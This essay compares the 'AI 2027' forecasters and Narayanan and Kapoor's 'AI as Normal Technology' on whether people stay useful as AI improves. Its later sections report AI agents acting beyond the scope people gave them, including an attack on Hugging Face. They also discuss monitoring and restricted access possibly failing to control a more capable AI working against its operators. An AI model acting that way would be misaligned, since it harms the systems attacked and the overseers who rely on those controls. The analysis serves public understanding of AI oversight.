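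Chess suits computers unusually well, though. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, a program can practise millions of games overnight, and nobody has to decide what counts as winning. Hospital managers planning staffing, by contrast, have to weigh waiting times against cost and exhausted nurses, and the staff know things that nobody has written down. A person who is worse than the AI at every calculation may still improve the plan by telling the AI what matters. Chess is evidence that a human contribution can disappear, but we can't infer from it how long that takes in work where people must first work out the goal.

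### Why faster AI puts pressure on firms to remove people

The forecasters' economic argument holds if people are slow, even if they don't make the work worse. By Amdahl's law, which also limits how far AI can speed up research, the part of the work that people keep determines the most the whole job can speed up.

| Share of the original work left to people | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
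|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If people must do 10 percent of the work, AI can make the job at most ten times faster. When the AI is 100 times faster than a person, that 10 percent takes up 92 percent of the job's total time.

The pressure to remove people also grows as AI improves. With AI that is ten times faster, a firm that cuts the human share of the work from 10 percent to 1 percent finishes 1.7 times as fast. With AI that is 100 times faster, the same cut makes it finish 5.5 times as fast. A firm that keeps its reviewers may then find that a competitor without them delivers in a fifth of the time.

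Amdahl's law assumes that people and AI take turns on one job. A firm with many jobs can let the AI start the next one while a person checks the previous one, and it can hire more people to check. Each job then takes a tenth of the labour, and that saving may be enough for the firm. The argument is therefore strongest where being first matters a great deal, as in financial trading or the race to build better AI.

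### When firms have reasons to keep them

Unclear goals are one reason people may stay useful as AI improves. When a client hires an outside company to build software, it takes a long time to specify exactly what the software should do. A faster AI can still build the wrong program. Its speed helps if the client recognises the problem at once and can ask for another version, but it helps much less if the mistake appears only after a year of use.

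People can also stay useful where errors do serious harm, because reviewing the work can be worthwhile even when mistakes are rare. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, gives the example of a program that the company Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found.

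The essay's other example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving business. This is some evidence that carelessness can be bad for business. But Waymo's cars now carry passengers without a driver. Drivers stayed in the cars for many years because errors had serious consequences, and they were removed once the cars were reliable enough.

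Law can keep people involved for longer, because a legislature can require a responsible person however good the AI becomes. Doctors are liable for malpractice, and regulators supervise medical devices. Such rules reduce the competitive pressure to remove people, since rivals have to follow them too. However, making someone responsible doesn't guarantee that the person is useful. An employee who approves one decision every 30 seconds can sign 960 in an eight-hour day, and will probably catch very few mistakes.

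### The reply from "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the academics who wrote that essay, give the fullest reply to the forecasters. They expect AI to keep improving, but they compare it to electricity and think even very capable AI will change work over decades, with people staying in control of it.

Part of their case is that organisations adopt technology slowly. Companies must turn a model into products, workers must change their habits, and firms must reorganise. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. That figure predates useful coding agents, so it illustrates the argument better than it describes current use.

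Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI might be able to run a bank better than its directors, but it has no power over the bank until someone gives it access to the accounts. They therefore want companies to limit what AI systems can reach, watch for unusual behaviour and make actions reversible. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in these ways and specifying what it should do.

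They also claim that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They accept that chess is an exception but expect few others, because most work doesn't depend on calculating very fast. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they explain that better AI would improve the teams' tools as well. But if any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in human ability, the claim is hard to test. A fair test would compare an AI alone with a team using the same AI. If the team does no better, the forecast doesn't need its human members.

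The pair applied their ideas to programming in June 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They divide the work into deciding what to build, carrying it out, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has shortened the second part, but the other two need people who understand the program and the business. Older studies found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time writing code, so if coding took no time, the whole job would go 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast. The 30 percent rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured falls within that range, and is what you would expect if coding had been 23 percent of the work and now took no time.

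Employment figures fit this account so far. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Five years at that rate would leave about 14 percent fewer jobs than otherwise.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say that people's role in deciding what to build and in being accountable for it doesn't depend on being more capable than AI. They are right about accountability, because a society can insist on holding a person responsible even if a machine would do better. But deciding what to build involves understanding users, markets and an organisation's priorities, and an AI could get better at all of these. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once AI can make a decision, everyone can get that decision cheaply, so people move on to harder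 ones, but this holds only as long as people remain better at the harder ones.

Practitioners have taken up the argument mainly as a reason to keep experienced engineers and not to hurry. According to the 2025 guide, AI strategy leads in several industries said the essay matched what they had thought before the hype made them doubt themselves. These readers chose to get in touch, so they may not be typical. Willison (2026), who builds software with agents, relayed the June essay's case against mass layoffs. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a former IBM executive, uses the difference between programming and software engineering to explain how human abilities differ from AI's.

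The essay only partly supports Howard. Narayanan and Kapoor reject systems in which a person approves every action. They think the person either ends up approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor, which is nearly the forecasters' argument. They defend a role more like a crane operator's, in which the machine does the heavy lifting and the person keeps it under control. But Howard wants people to stay close enough to the work to learn from it, and someone supervising 50 agents may not learn much about any of their tasks.

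Supervision also has limits. The June essay reports that directing agents left Willison mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. It also cites a study of programmers who volunteered their records, in which people kept only 44 percent of the code that agents wrote. People are still useful if they can tell which code to keep, but that work is tiring, and better models will probably make more of it unnecessary.

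### How the AI 2027 authors answer

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, so it matters little if hospitals are slow to adopt AI. The adopters that matter most in the *AI 2027* scenario are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories already know how to use AI, face few regulations and can try a new model on the day it is ready. If they automate AI research, slow adoption elsewhere won't hold back the technology.

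This answer is good for AI research but weaker for the rest of the economy, because a laboratory could have an extraordinary model while most accountants still worked much as before. The two sides also disagree about how fast adoption has been. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two figures evidently measure very different uses of AI, and neither shows how often the AI changed what a doctor did.

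Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two decades of gradual testing. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from the machines' poor use of experience, which could improve. This weakens any claim that there is a fixed limit on how fast AI can learn from the real world, but it doesn't show that the improvement is close. Teenagers also start with about 16 years' experience of the physical world.

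The forecasters' most important objection is that monitoring and restricted access probably wouldn't control a much more capable AI that was working against its operators. They agree that these measures are valuable while AI is near human level, and their own scenario relies on them to gain time. They compare the harder task to protecting a computer from a national spy agency rather than from ordinary criminals. If the measures failed, people would need an AI that wouldn't try to harm them.

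Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody has to give a system so much power. But a company competing with others has reasons to do so, since every restriction slows it down. They also conceded in May 2026 that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker needn't wait for an organisation to reorganise before causing harm. Their case on safety therefore depends on building stronger defences.

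### What both sides agree on

The two groups published a joint statement in November 2025, Asterisk Magazine's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It turns on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and that does virtually everything they can do faster and more cheaply. Their main points of agreement were:

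- Until strong AGI exists, people whose tasks AI takes over can usually move to others, and the remaining human steps will limit how much the whole process speeds up.
- If strong AGI arrived within ten years, AI would no longer be a normal technology.
- AI may soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks and still fail at everyday jobs, such as booking a flight, in 2029.
- Nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably act as people intend, so current AI should not control critical systems.
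- Outsiders need to know what laboratories are doing, and a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

People stay useful because they can move to tasks that AI can't yet do. Strong AGI would by definition be better at moving to new tasks too, so people could no longer stay useful this way. These two points largely settle the argument about bottlenecks, but the groups disagree about when strong AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, and they think strong AGI would need long practice in the real world. *AI 2027* judged strong AGI more likely than not within a decade.

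Both sides seem to have underestimated how fast AI's technical abilities would grow. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by autumn 2026 GPT-6 Astra had disproved a conjecture from 1931, though it is debatable whether mathematics counts as science here. They also expected that AI would be unable to work alone for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that evidence was mounting that agents could do this on certain kinds of tasks. The forecast of what people would still be doing has held up better. In October 2026, agents working alone still failed at most of OpenAI's longer research tasks, and researchers had to step in.

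### Agents that exceeded their limits

*OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) describes how AI agents acted outside the scope that people had given them during 2026. For someone who favours human-AI interaction, this is a reason to keep people closer to the work, with narrower permissions for agents and a clear view of what each one is doing. A forecaster can take it as a sign that human involvement won't keep pace, because the agents belonged to a leading laboratory that had the expertise and motive to watch them.

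The June essay on software engineers had called damage from poorly supervised agents a "man bites dog" story, which makes the news because it is unusual. That view became harder to defend a month later, when OpenAI's agents caused the damage. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the alarmed talk of rogue minds that followed misdirects public concern. Even if he is right about the language, it still matters why the restrictions failed.

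Both readings fit what happened, but they lead to different predictions. If better controls and closer involvement are enough, such incidents should become rarer even as agents do more work. Checking this would require data on how often people leave agents unsupervised on high-stakes tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the lack of such data as one of the most critical gaps in current knowledge about AI.
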